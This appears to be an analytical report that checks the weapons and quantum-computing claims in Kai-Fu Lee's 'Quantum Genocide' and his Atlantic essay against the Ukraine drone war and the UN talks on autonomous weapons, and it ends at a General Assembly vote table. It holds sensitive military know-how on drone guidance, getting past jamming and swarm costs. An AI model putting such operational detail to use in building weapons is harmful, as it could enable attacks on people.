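# "Quantum Genocide" in AI 2041: its claims about autonomous weapons and quantum computing, checked against events to December 2026

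## The story, Lee's commentary and the Atlantic essay

"Quantum Genocide" is the seventh of ten short stories in Lee and Chen's *AI 2041* (2021), a book about how artificial intelligence (AI) might change life by 2041. In the story, a physicist builds a quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to solve certain problems far faster than ordinary computers can. The physicist also sends drones that fly and kill without a pilot to attack powerful people on a list. A commentary by Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist and investor, follows each story. Lee wrote that some of the technology in "Quantum Genocide" already existed in 2021 and that the rest would probably arrive within twenty years. He also adapted material from the book for an Atlantic essay on weapons, *The Third Revolution in Warfare* (2021). His claims can now be checked against the war in Ukraine, the United Nations talks on autonomous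 weapons and five years of work on quantum computers.

### The authors and their method

Lee earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, worked at Apple and Microsoft, and was president of Google China from 2005 to 2009, according to the biography that accompanies his digest of *AI 2041* for the Next Big Idea Club. When the book came out, he ran Sinovation Ventures, a venture capital firm. Chen Qiufan is a science fiction writer and the author of the novel *Waste Tide*. *Exploring Humanity's Many Possible AI Futures* (Robbins, 2021) credits him with twelve Chinese Nebula Awards. Before the book, Lee had developed an AI model that imitated Chen's prose, and a story Chen wrote with it won a literary prize in 2019, according to Hernandez in *The Digital Age of Enlightenment*.

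Chen wrote the stories in *AI 2041* in Chinese, four translators put them into English, and Lee wrote the commentaries. Wolfe observes in *Gary K. Wolfe Reviews AI 2041* (2022) that both men kept to developments that might come within twenty years. Lee explained in Flannery's interview, *"AI 2041" Co-Author Kai-Fu Lee Talks About AI's Sweeping Future* (2021), that a shorter span would not seem revolutionary and a longer one "wouldn't be a responsible prediction". He calls the result "scientific fiction". His introduction, which Robbins quotes, lists more than 70 innovations that he thought had a better than 80 percent chance of arriving by 2041. The commentary on "Quantum Genocide" covers quantum computers, the security of bitcoin, autonomous weapons and existential threat.

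Most of the book is hopeful. Hernandez thought it too hopeful, closer to boosterism than to inquiry. In *How AI Will Completely Change the Way We Live*, an extract that Time published, Lee (2021) said he was confident that regulation, private-sector mechanisms and new technology would together take care of AI's risks, and he mentioned autonomous weapons only once, as an extreme misuse. Three days earlier, in The Atlantic, he had described the competition to build these weapons as "a race toward oblivion". The two statements are hard to reconcile. Lee is clearly not a habitual alarmist, which is a reason to take his warning about weapons seriously, but it doesn't make the details accurate.

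### The plot

A blog post, tianpan.co's *AI 2041*, gives the fullest account of the plot. A hacker named Robin and her crew are working from a derelict fishing boat near a heavily protected data centre at Keflavík, in Iceland. They are trying to steal the bitcoins of Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, by using quantum computing to break the encryption that protects the coins. During the theft, they discover that someone is hacking them.

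The villain is Marc Rousseau, a European physicist who has made a breakthrough in quantum computing. He has lost people he loved to a disaster linked to climate change, which Aibrary, a book-summary service, identifies as a wildfire that killed his family. According to Aibrary, he robs early bitcoin wallets to pay for a wave of drone attacks on leaders and the world's oil infrastructure. The drones target a "Doomsday Blacklist" of people he holds responsible. He also plans nuclear strikes that would wreck global communications, using weapons disguised as space cargo. Robin and an ally named Xavier race to stop him. They find a way to limit the damage, but it forces a choice between saving the world's communication networks and saving a great many lives.

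Named sources support the main lines of the plot. V. Jagannathan's review in 3M Health Information Systems' *AI Talk* describes a European setting, a mad scientist, and a Kazakh hacker who saves the world from genocide. The publisher's blurb, reproduced on BookWyrm's *AI 2041* page, places a rogue scientist in Munich and mentions quantum computing, computer vision and revenge. The sources differ slightly on the victims. In the blog post, Rousseau kills world leaders over climate inaction, whereas Lee, in The Atlantic, describes a Unabomber-like terrorist who kills business elites and other prominent people. Lee's description should take precedence. It also means the title uses "genocide" loosely, since powerful individuals are not an ethnic or religious group.

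In the story, a quantum computer provides the money for the drones. But Lee says a drone that can assassinate a chosen person costs $1,000, so a killer with 300 names on a list would need only $300,000, which could be raised without a quantum computer. His claims about weapons could therefore be right even if his claim about quantum computing is wrong, and vice versa.

### The argument in The Atlantic

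Lee published the essay on 11 September 2021, twenty years after the attacks on New York and Washington. He starts with suicide terrorism and asks what would happen if attackers no longer needed a person willing to die. He argues that autonomous weapons are the third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms. He sees land mines and guided missiles as early steps, and says the real change comes when a machine can search for a person, decide to attack and kill them with no human involved.

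In this report, an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, finds, selects and attacks a target without further human action. This definition is slightly wider than Lee's, which refers to killing people, because it also includes weapons that target equipment such as tanks.

Lee offers three pieces of evidence that such weapons already existed. The Israeli Harpy drone flies to an area, looks for particular targets and destroys them with an explosive warhead. The short film *Slaughterbots* shows bird-sized drones that seek out a particular person and fire a small charge into the skull at point-blank range. Lee also writes that "one such drone" nearly killed the president of Venezuela in 2018. He says an experienced hobbyist could build one for less than $1,000, using parts sold online and software that anyone can download.

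These examples differ greatly in their value as evidence. The Harpy is a real weapon that fits the definition, but it is a military one. The film is fiction. The Venezuelan attack would matter most, since it was real and aimed at a single person, but Lee never says whether the drone found its own way to the president or a pilot steered it, and by his own definition that determines whether it was autonomous. The case for the $1,000 assassin therefore rests on the inference that because the parts are cheap and the software is free, the whole weapon must be cheap and feasible. Separate parts are hard to make work together reliably, so the claim needs a working example.

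Lee then predicts that the weapons will become more intelligent, more precise, faster and cheaper, and will learn to form swarms, whose members coordinate and can cover for losses. He puts the theoretical cost of a swarm of 10,000 drones at as little as $10 million, and says it could wipe out half a city. That figure is the $1,000 price of one drone multiplied by 10,000, and includes nothing for launching the swarm or making the drones work together. If each drone carries a charge meant to kill one person, 10,000 of them can kill at most about 10,000 people, or half of a small town. Levelling half a city would take larger warheads, and so larger and more expensive drones.

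Lee grants that autonomous weapons would have benefits. Machines could save soldiers' lives by fighting in their place. A responsible army could use them to target combatants more selectively and spare civilians, children and its own side, much as a self-driving car can brake for a driver who is about to crash. They could also defend people against assassins.

He thinks the harms far outweigh these benefits, and puts the moral one first. Nearly every ethical and religious system demands a strong justification for taking a life, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has called machines with the discretion to do so "morally repugnant". Lee also argues that autonomous weapons would make killing easier to contemplate. Few people will give their lives for a cause, which has always limited suicide attacks, but an attacker using an autonomous weapon would not have to die. Armies have established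 ways to decide who is accountable for a soldier's error, but nobody has settled who is accountable for a weapon that chose its own target, so an aggressor might escape blame for breaches of humanitarian law and go to war more readily.

His next point links the essay to the story. An autonomous weapon could recognise its victim by face or gait, or trace the signals of a phone or another connected device. Lee argues that a machine that can do this to one person can do it to every member of a group, which makes genocide possible. Recognition is enough to find somebody whose face is already on file, but to find a whole people, an attacker needs either a list of its members or an outward sign that reliably marks them. The essay does not explain where either would come from.

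Lee's last worry in this part is the judgement of AI systems, which work within narrow domains and lack common sense. He holds that no amount of training will let them fully understand the consequences of an attack. If they were in charge of fighting that moves faster than people can follow, a clash could escalate before anyone stopped it, possibly as far as nuclear war.

### Why Lee expects an arms race

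The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, warned in a 2015 open letter that a global arms race in AI weapons was virtually inevitable. Lee agrees. He argues that countries can get ahead in many ways, by making the smallest, fastest or stealthiest autonomous weapons, and that these weapons are cheap enough for smaller countries to compete. He names Israel as one that had already entered the race. Each government can be nearly certain that its rivals will build the weapons, so each feels compelled to do the same. Lee quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who expected range, speed and payload to limit these weapons more than flaws in their AI. Russell also expected millions of them, against which people would be defenceless.

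According to Lee, deterrence kept the nuclear arms race from ending in catastrophe, because a country that strikes first can expect to be destroyed in return. Deterrence works only if the victim knows who attacked and the attacker has something to lose. Lee thinks autonomous weapons undermine both conditions, because a surprise attack may be untraceable and the attacker may be a terrorist group with no territory to hit back at. Yet he also expects such attacks to provoke very fast retaliation. A victim who cannot trace an attack has nobody to retaliate against, so the two fears are compatible only if governments guess who attacked and guess wrong. That danger is real, but the argument then depends heavily on how hard attribution turns out to be. An autonomous drone doesn't need the radio link that might reveal a pilot, but it still leaves wreckage, components with a supply history, and a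 launch site.

### Three remedies and a change of tone

Lee considers three solutions and sees problems with each. One is to keep a human in the loop, requiring a person to approve every lethal attack. Much of an autonomous weapon's advantage comes from the speed and precision it gains by acting without that approval, so a country that wants to win the arms race may refuse. The rule would also be hard to enforce and easy to evade. Even if it were followed, the protection would depend on the character and judgement of the person approving the attack.

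The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots supported a ban, as did a letter with 3,000 signatories, including Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. Lee is less critical of this proposal. He notes that earlier bans on blinding lasers and on chemical and biological weapons appear to have worked, and he sees the main obstacle as political, since the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia all opposed a ban as premature. Regulation, the remaining option, is difficult because it needs a definition of autonomous weapons that doesn't cover too much other military equipment, and a way to check for violations. For the distant future, Lee suggests that countries might agree to fight only with robots, or only in software, but admits that such solutions are difficult to imagine.

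Within a month Lee sounded more pessimistic about the ban. On 7 October 2021 he discussed the book with the journalist John Markoff at an online event of the Computer History Museum. According to the museum's account, *Twenty Years From Now* (Parsons, 2021), he thought it was probably too late for a complete ban, and also too late to enforce a rule that only a human may trigger a weapon. He suggested legislation together with hardware built into the machines to detect harmful use. He hoped the book would prompt experts to discuss global standards but feared that it might take a catastrophe to make the world act. The hardware idea fits his belief, stated in the Time extract, that technology often offers the best cure for the problems it creates. It is hard to reconcile with the $1,000 drone, however, because a hobbyist who assembles a weapon from loose parts and free software will leave out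 the safeguard that a manufacturer could install.

### The claims that events can test

Only Lee's commentary and essay count as predictions here. Chen's story is fiction, so it isn't wrong just because no physicist has hidden nuclear weapons in space cargo. Lee describes the book's scenarios as realistic and possible, but that is a much weaker claim than a forecast.

The quantum claim requires a distinction between physical and logical qubits. A qubit is the quantum counterpart of the bit in an ordinary computer. A physical qubit is one hardware unit, and it makes frequent errors because its surroundings disturb it. A logical qubit is a reliable qubit that engineers build from many physical ones by error correction. In lecture slides, the physicist John Preskill (2026) explains that the protected information lies in a joint state of many physical qubits, where the environment cannot get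 at it. According to PostQuantum's *Quantum Computing*, one Google prototype used 49 physical qubits to make a single logical one.

tianpan.co reports that Lee saw an 80% chance of a working quantum computer by 2041 with 4,000 logical qubits and over a million physical ones, enough for the code-breaking in the story. That works out at 250 or more physical qubits for each logical one. The figure is second-hand, and 80 percent is also the threshold for the book's whole list of innovations, so the summary may have run the two together. The qubit counts are specific enough that they probably do come from Lee.

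Lee's claims about weapons are hard to date because he writes of a "clear and present danger" and the "near-term future" but never names a year. The table therefore sorts them by the tense and meaning of his sentences. In the Time extract he says that people tend to overestimate what a technology can do in five years and underestimate what it can do in twenty. By December 2026 a little over five years have passed, so by his own rule his claims about the near future may look overestimated.

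| Claim | Period | How firmly Lee put it |
|---|---|---|
| A hobbyist can build a drone that assassinates a chosen person for under $1,000 | 2021 | As fact |
| Autonomous weapons can pick out victims by face, gait or phone signal | 2021 | As fact |
| A swarm of 10,000 drones, for about $10 million, could destroy half a city | Near future | Possible in theory |
| Countries race to build autonomous weapons | Under way in 2021, faster in the near future | Inevitable |
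| Attackers can strike first without being traced | Near future | "May" happen |
| Countries that want to win refuse to keep a human in the loop | Near future | "May" happen |
| A quantum computer can break the encryption on old bitcoins and steal them | 2041 | 80% chance, according to tianpan.co |

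## Armed drones in Ukraine and Lee's claims about autonomous weapons

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, five months after Lee's essay appeared. Drones now fly about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Their share of the casualties is less certain. An Asia Times column cites an estimate of around 96 percent, but a column is weak evidence for such an exact figure.

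Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones in 2024, according to CSIS's earlier study, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. The most common Ukrainian-built type is the FPV (first-person view) drone, a small, cheap aircraft whose pilot sees through its camera. Noema's *The Warfare Of The Future Is Already Here* gives a price of $500. Front-line operators told CSIS that only 10 to 15 percent of missions with these drones succeed, and that even very skilled pilots succeed in 30 to 50 percent.

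### One attack, step by step

An FPV strike takes three to six people: a pilot for each drone, an operator who watches the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides whether to attack. In the simplest case, the pilot steers the drone all the way to impact. With terminal guidance, which Ukrainians call last-mile navigation, software steers the drone during the last part of the flight.

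The 2025 CSIS study describes a strike with the VGI-9, one of the most widely used guidance modules. The pilot enters a PIN to unlock the targeting function, flies to the area and searches for a target on live video. If jamming cuts the radio link on the way, a cruise-control mode holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area. The pilot confirms a target by eye and locks on to it. The software then flies the approach and completes the strike, and it can follow a vehicle moving at up to 80 km/h. If the link still works, the pilot can nudge the drone towards a weak spot in the armour.

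A person therefore searches for and chooses the target before software carries out the approach and strike. By Lee's standard, this makes the drone closer to a guided missile than to an autonomous weapon.

Other software also helps find targets. ZIR, a kit about the size of a bar of soap, recognises infantry, cars, trucks, artillery and tanks, and locks on from 1 km away. The operator may then only have to accept a suggestion. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs machine operational realities from Ukraine's frontline* raises this concern about Avengers, a Ukrainian system that searches drone and camera feeds for targets, because exhausted analysts may approve suggestions they have no time to check. In GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, an interviewee recalls that recognition software once mistook a Ukrainian soldier for a Russian. Nobody died,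 but the people who saw the error concluded that they could not leave such decisions to a machine.

Publicity often blurs these differences. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine reportedly deploys AI drone motherships in first autonomous combat strikes* calls the strikes autonomous but quotes an operator who sets the waypoints and chooses the targets. President Zelenskyy announced in April 2026 that Ukraine had captured a Russian position with only ground robots and drones. That attack was unmanned but not necessarily autonomous. In a similar operation in December 2024, people steered the ground robots by remote control, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*.

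### Jamming, and two ways around it

Armies want terminal guidance mainly because of jamming. A jammer floods the frequencies a drone uses, so its pilot can no longer steer it. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that work within 200 to 300 metres, which is where an FPV drone makes its final approach. A drone that locks on from a kilometre away no longer needs its pilot by the time it comes within the jammer's range. Hills and buildings can also cut the signal, and a video delay of two to three seconds makes it very hard for a pilot to hit a fast vehicle manually.

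CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises drones' success rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, so one or two drones can do the work of eight or nine. It relies largely on interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, some of whom sell the navigation modules, and the real gain may be smaller. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) reports weaker results. Footage from January 2024 shows a Lancet-3, a factory-built Russian attack drone, locking on to an armoured vehicle and then veering away at the last minute.

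Both armies also found a way around radio jamming that needs no AI, the fibre-optic drone. It unspools a thin cable that carries the pilot's commands, so jamming cannot block them. According to the Institute for the Study of War, both sides had trouble with machine learning at the front in 2024 and early 2025 and put their effort into fibre-optic drones instead. The cable adds weight and can snag, and War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal, reports that countermeasures are on the way. Lee expected military pressure to push people out of the decision, but in this case it produced a weapon that the pilot controls until impact.

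### Swarms

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, told 80,000 Hours that the drones in Ukraine were mostly remotely controlled and did not really cooperate. He stressed that 10,000 drones hunting separately are very different from 10,000 hunting together.

Small swarms are an exception, and Ukraine was already using them in 2025. Cherevko (2025), in *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets*, relays a Wall Street Journal report on software from the company Swarmer that lets drones decide the order of attack among themselves and adjust when one runs low on battery. The headline overstates the software's autonomy. "You set the target and they do the rest," says an officer whose unit had used the system more than 100 times, in *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low contact high autonomy drones*.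 Swarmer says that people approve the strikes, according to Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*.

These groups are much smaller than the one Lee imagined. According to Aeronaut Media, most missions used three drones, though groups of up to 25 have worked and Swarmer has tested control of more than 100. Early missions overloaded the drones' own network, which suggests that coordination gets harder as numbers grow. In May 2026, *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) reported clear progress but found nobody willing to predict when larger swarms would be ready.

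### Has a drone already chosen its own victim?

The oldest disputed case, which predates Lee's essay, involves the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts on Libya reported that forces allied with the Tripoli government had used it against retreating fighters the year before. The panel called it a lethal autonomous weapon that could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that the drones had operated in that mode or killed anyone, though some readers took the report to describe the first time an autonomous weapon had hunted people. The manufacturer, STM, said that an operator must order each attack. Lee's essay does not mention the Kargu-2, although it would have supported his argument better than a fictional film.

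In October 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its Scout drone had carried out attacks on its own, on a small scale. According to the company, the software could recognise 64 kinds of Russian military equipment. Saker is the only source for the attacks. If they happened as it described, the Scout was an autonomous weapon, though it looked for vehicles and other hardware more than for people.

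A third claim, from the drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, surfaced in June 2026. He said that ten drones had cut their communications near the town of Chasiv Yar in mid-2024, searched for Russian soldiers and killed them with no human decision. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that, if confirmed, this would be the first publicly reported combat use of fully autonomous weapons against people. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. The same article states that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception, which is hard to reconcile with its army buying thousands of terminal guidance systems.

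The best evidence concerns a Russian drone, the V2U. Ukrainian technicians who examined captured V2Us found no communication parts for an operator to control the drone, but did find a computer powerful enough to run recognition software. Observers also saw V2Us choose targets independently and fly in groups, apparently using painted markings to stay together. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) concludes from this that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system, and has kept developing it despite civilian casualties. The missing radio shows only that nobody steered the drone in flight, since a drone without a radio can still fly to a place that somebody chose beforehand. The case for full autonomy therefore rests on the observed behaviour. Much of the evidence also comes from Ukraine, which is Russia's enemy.

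Analysts disagree about how to classify the V2U, and one paper seems to contradict itself. *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, says that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy" and that the V2U comes closest, but later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The two statements are consistent if the first uses a stricter standard, requiring a weapon to take a goal, plan its own route and work out how to strike. Lee requires only that the machine search, decide and kill, which the V2U probably does at least some of the time.

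| Step | Ordinary FPV drone | FPV drone with VGI-9 | Swarmer group | V2U, if Bondar is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Pilot | Pilot | People, with a reconnaissance drone | Software |
| Choice of target | Pilot and commander | Pilot and commander | People | Software |
| Approach | Pilot | Software | Software | Software |
| Strike | Pilot | Software | Software, which also sets the order | Software |

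### The $1,000 assassin

Lee was close on price. The Washington Examiner describes an American-made one-way attack drone at about $1,000. An FPV drone costs about $500, and The Decoder reports that a company called The Fourth Law mass-produces a guidance module for $50 to $100. At these prices, using eight or nine unguided FPV drones per target costs at least $4,000, while using one or two guided ones costs $550 to $1,200. Lee's claim about free software also holds up, since ZIR's makers trained it on openly available data and use ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot.

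Lee's claim that an experienced hobbyist could make such a weapon in 2021 is harder to defend. The Russian and Ukrainian armies had engineers and constant practice, but three years later they were still struggling to make machine vision work at the front. Fitting the ready-made ZIR kit to a new type of drone takes several weeks to a month. The hobbyist would also need a reliable explosive charge, which online drone shops don't sell.

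These products also do not recognise particular people. ZIR can tell infantry from a tank, but an assassin's drone must identify one face in a crowd while moving, and from far enough away to attack. The Ukrainian and Libyan cases all concern soldiers or equipment, so even if they are all genuine, none involved a drone that recognised a named victim.

Lee's own example of "one such drone" was a piloted aircraft that sold for about five times his price. On 4 August 2018, explosives went off in the air while President Nicolás Maduro was speaking at a military parade in Caracas. Maduro was unhurt. Venezuela's interior minister, Néstor Reverol, identified the aircraft as two DJI Matrice 600s, six-rotor camera drones that sold for roughly $5,000 each, and said each carried about a kilogram of plastic explosive. People who said they had organised the attack told CNN in 2019 that they had practised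 flying the drones by hand. Reverol said that jamming had thrown one of the drones off course, so the attack failed in part because the drone needed its pilot. A drone with terminal guidance might have got through the jamming. The attack was therefore a fair warning about what could come next, but it is poor evidence that such autonomous weapons already existed.

The killing closest to Lee's description used a machine gun mounted on a parked truck, not a drone. It killed the Iranian nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in November 2020. An Iranian commander said that the gun had used AI to single him out. But the New York Times reported in September 2021 that a sniper in another country had recognised him and fired the gun by satellite link, and that AI had corrected for the signal delay and the movement of Fakhrizadeh's car.

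### Ten thousand drones and half a city

At Ukrainian FPV prices, Lee's swarm of 10,000 drones would cost about $5 million, half his own figure. Ukraine already uses drones on this scale routinely. CSIS puts its consumption at hundreds of thousands a month, and 300,000 a month would mean 10,000 a day. The Asia Times column's figure of 60,000 FPV drones a day, or 1.8 million a month, looks too high by comparison. The drones are spread along a front of more than 1,000 km and flown by separate pilots, and they have not done in a day what Lee feared from a swarm.

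Long-range raids are a closer comparison, since they send many drones against cities at once. Russia launched 805 drones and decoys at Ukraine in one night in September 2025, a record at the time. PTI reported that Ukraine's air force stopped 747 of them, or 93 percent, and counted 56 drone strikes at 37 locations. The Shahed-type drones used in such raids usually carry about 50 kg of explosive, so the strikes delivered roughly 2.8 tonnes across the whole country.

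As of June 2026, the most drones Russia had launched in one day was 948, on 24 March, according to Meduza's *Ukraine sends 992 drones at Russia in a single day* (2026). That raid ran through the night and the following day, apparently to wear out the defences first, and Reader Supported News' *Largest Strike of War* lists 15 recorded impacts. Ukraine has since sent more drones at Russia in a single raid. Moscow counted 1,336 in a mid-November 2026 attack, according to ABC News' *Ukraine fires 1,336 drones into Russia in one of war's largest attacks* (2026). The previous record was 1,254, on 29 October, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Ukraine unleashes record drone barrage on Russia, damages Crimea bridge*.

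These raids kill people, but far fewer than half a city's population. Associated Press' *Ukraine launches one of its largest aerial attacks of the war* (2026) reports that a Ukrainian attack in August 2026 killed at least six people. Russia said it had downed 822 drones in that attack. Associated Press' *At least 10 reported killed across Ukraine* (2026) reports that Russian drones killed at least ten civilians across Ukraine on 28 November.

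A $1,000 drone also carries far less than a Shahed. If each of Lee's 10,000 drones carried 2 kg of explosive and every one arrived, they would deliver 20 tonnes. Allied bombers dropped nearly 200 times as much, about 3,900 tons, to destroy the centre of Dresden in February 1945. 10,000 Shahed-type drones would carry 500 tonnes, but they would cost $200 million even at $20,000 each, which is near the bottom of the usual estimates.

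The raids don't support Lee's claim that $10 million could buy the destruction of half a city, and the arithmetic strongly contradicts it if destruction means destroying buildings. Tonnage is an incomplete measure of harm, however, because a precise drone can do more harm per kilogram than a bomb dropped from high altitude, and a real swarm might aim at people, power stations or hospitals. The 93 percent interception rate also might not hold against 10,000 drones arriving together, since defenders can run out of ammunition.

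### Can an attacker stay hidden?

Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, on 1 June 2025, showed how well an attacker can conceal a launch. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, smuggled 117 drones into Russia and launched them from trucks at airbases, including one in Siberia more than 4,000 km from Ukraine (Foreign Affairs, 2025). The SBU said it hit 41 aircraft, while US officials estimated about 20, of which perhaps ten were destroyed. Pilots in Ukraine steered the drones over Russian mobile networks. The SBU said that some drones that lost their signal used AI to follow a planned route to a target people had already designated, which is terminal guidance over a longer final stretch of the flight.

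Ukraine claimed the operation the same day. If it hadn't, Russia would still have had the trucks and wreckage as evidence, and an obvious suspect. Wartime attacks are generally a weak test of Lee's fear, because each side knows who its enemy is.

Unclaimed incidents are a better test of the claim. In January 2018, thirteen drones with home-made bombs attacked two Russian bases in Syria, and no group claimed responsibility. Russia recovered several drones and announced where they had taken off, which narrowed the list of suspects but did not establish who had built them. In September 2025, unidentified drones closed Copenhagen airport for several hours. They attacked nothing and left no wreckage, and Danish police could not say at the time who had flown them.

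Small Wars Journal argues that autonomy will make attribution harder, because a drone with no data link leaves no operator logs or video feeds. Wreckage remains, but its parts may reveal little about who launched the drone. More than half of the AI-related components that Bondar traced in Russian drones came from companies headquartered in the United States. A terrorist who bought the same parts online would leave much the same evidence. Lee wrote only that a first strike "may" be untraceable, which is plausible, though the war in Ukraine has produced no clear example.

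### The arms race

Governments are racing to build drones. According to *Autonomous Systems Wage War*, President Putin said in April 2025 that Russia had made 1.5 million drones in the past year and needed many more. Russia plans to produce 130,000 large ones annually by 2030. The United States has committed over $1 billion to 340,000 small drones by 2027, or about $3,000 each. Its previous programme, Replicator, aimed for thousands of cheap autonomous systems but delivered hundreds. China paraded AI-powered drones through Beijing in September 2025.

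Most of these aircraft are not autonomous weapons, so production totals are weak evidence about the race Lee described. Of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine built in 2024, its forces bought 10,000 with AI enhancements, or about 0.5 percent, and people still chose the targets for those. American budgets are more direct evidence. The Pentagon set up the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in late 2025 with $225 million, and the request for the 2027 fiscal year was about $54 billion, roughly 240 times as much. Congress may not approve the request, but its size shows how seriously the Pentagon takes autonomy.

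Lee also thought that countries set on winning might refuse to keep a human in the loop. Russia's work on the V2U fits that prediction. Ukraine fits it less well. It is short of soldiers and so has a strong reason to automate, but its forces still ordinarily leave attack decisions to people, with a possible exception at Chasiv Yar. The clearest exception is a defensive weapon, the Octopus interceptor, which selects and attacks incoming uncrewed drones without waiting for a person to approve each one. The Cipher Brief explains that waiting for approval during a mass raid could lead to civilian deaths.

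## The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. In November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years drafting "an instrument", without settling whether it will be legally binding. Lee had written that the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia opposed a ban, and that regulation would be hard because nobody could agree on a definition. He also thought that countries set on winning an arms race might refuse to keep a human in the loop.

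### How one state can stop a text

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its restrictions on weapons are mostly in separate protocols, on subjects such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and each state chooses which protocols to join. Rules on autonomous weapons could become a sixth protocol.

The parties decide by consensus, so a single objection defeats a proposal. A government that dislikes a new protocol could simply stay out of it, but the consensus rule also lets that government stop everyone else from adopting it. Singapore gave the best defence of the rule at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, arguing that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building these weapons did not join (transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting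 Parties*). But the rule makes progress very slow. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, notes that the CCW has passed no new law regulating weapons in 30 years.

### From guiding principles to a draft text

The parties held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and then replaced them with a formal Group of Governmental Experts. In 2019 they endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles. One, which CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) quotes, is that "human responsibility" for decisions on the use of force "must be retained". The principles leave open whether a responsible person must approve each attack or need only switch the weapon on.

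Many states hoped that the review conference of December 2021, three months after Lee's essay, would open treaty negotiations. Instead it told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 the parties asked for something more definite, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a Dutch briefing (Netherlands and You), calls this "a carefully crafted formula". The wording allowed supporters and opponents of a treaty to work on the same document.

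That document was the rolling text, which the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, introduced in 2024 and revised as the talks went on. It had two tiers. One would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, for example because they cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians or because their effects are impossible to anticipate or limit. The other would permit the rest under conditions, including human judgement and control suited to the situation, limits on targets and on the area and duration of an attack, and proper testing and training. Most of the prohibitions restated existing law, which forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature.

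The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The report requires "control and human judgment" so that the use of these weapons complies with the law, and includes measures to reduce risk and hold people accountable. But reaching consensus required concessions. Brazil told the preparatory meeting that the prohibitions had been clearer in earlier versions, and that references to reliability, predictability and traceability had disappeared. France listed other omissions, such as legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a weapon's freedom to change its own mission parameters. Austria blamed a few delegations for demanding fundamental changes at the last minute. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch nevertheless judged the text a sufficient basis for negotiations.

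### The problem of definition

Lee had good reason to worry about definitions in 2021. That April CNAS, a Washington think tank, wrote that the lack of a definition had hampered the talks. How much a ban would cover also depends on the definition. China has said it favours a ban, but in a 2022 paper it counted weapons as "unacceptable" only if they had several extreme features, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started and that it can evolve on its own. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban on it would restrict them little.

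The expert group eventually agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. Its 2026 report describes them as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

Small changes in wording affect which weapons the definition covers. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the November 2024 draft referred to systems that "identify and/or select" a target and then engage it. The December 2025 *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) replaced "and/or" with "and", and the final report kept that change. A Ukrainian drone with terminal guidance therefore falls outside the definition, because its pilot selects the target. On a plain reading, so does the Octopus interceptor, because destroying an uncrewed drone kills nobody. The Russian V2U falls within the definition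 if it really chooses its own targets.

Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), finds the definition too loose in another respect. Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated, whereas the final one requires only that they operate together. In a military network, a sensor might find a target, a computer elsewhere confirm it and a third machine fire, with these roles changing from one attack to the next. Lawyers might then be unable to say in advance which machines make up the weapon and need a legal review. Lee was right that a definition would be difficult, but this delayed an agreement rather than preventing it. The harder dispute was over whether to make the rules binding.

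### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no state has a veto there, but its resolutions on weapons do not bind governments. It has passed three resolutions on autonomous weapons since 2023. The table shows the votes in its First Committee, where all members vote on disarmament texts before the full Assembly does. The 2025 figure of 156 votes in favour comes from Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups.

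| Year | For | Against | Abstained | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

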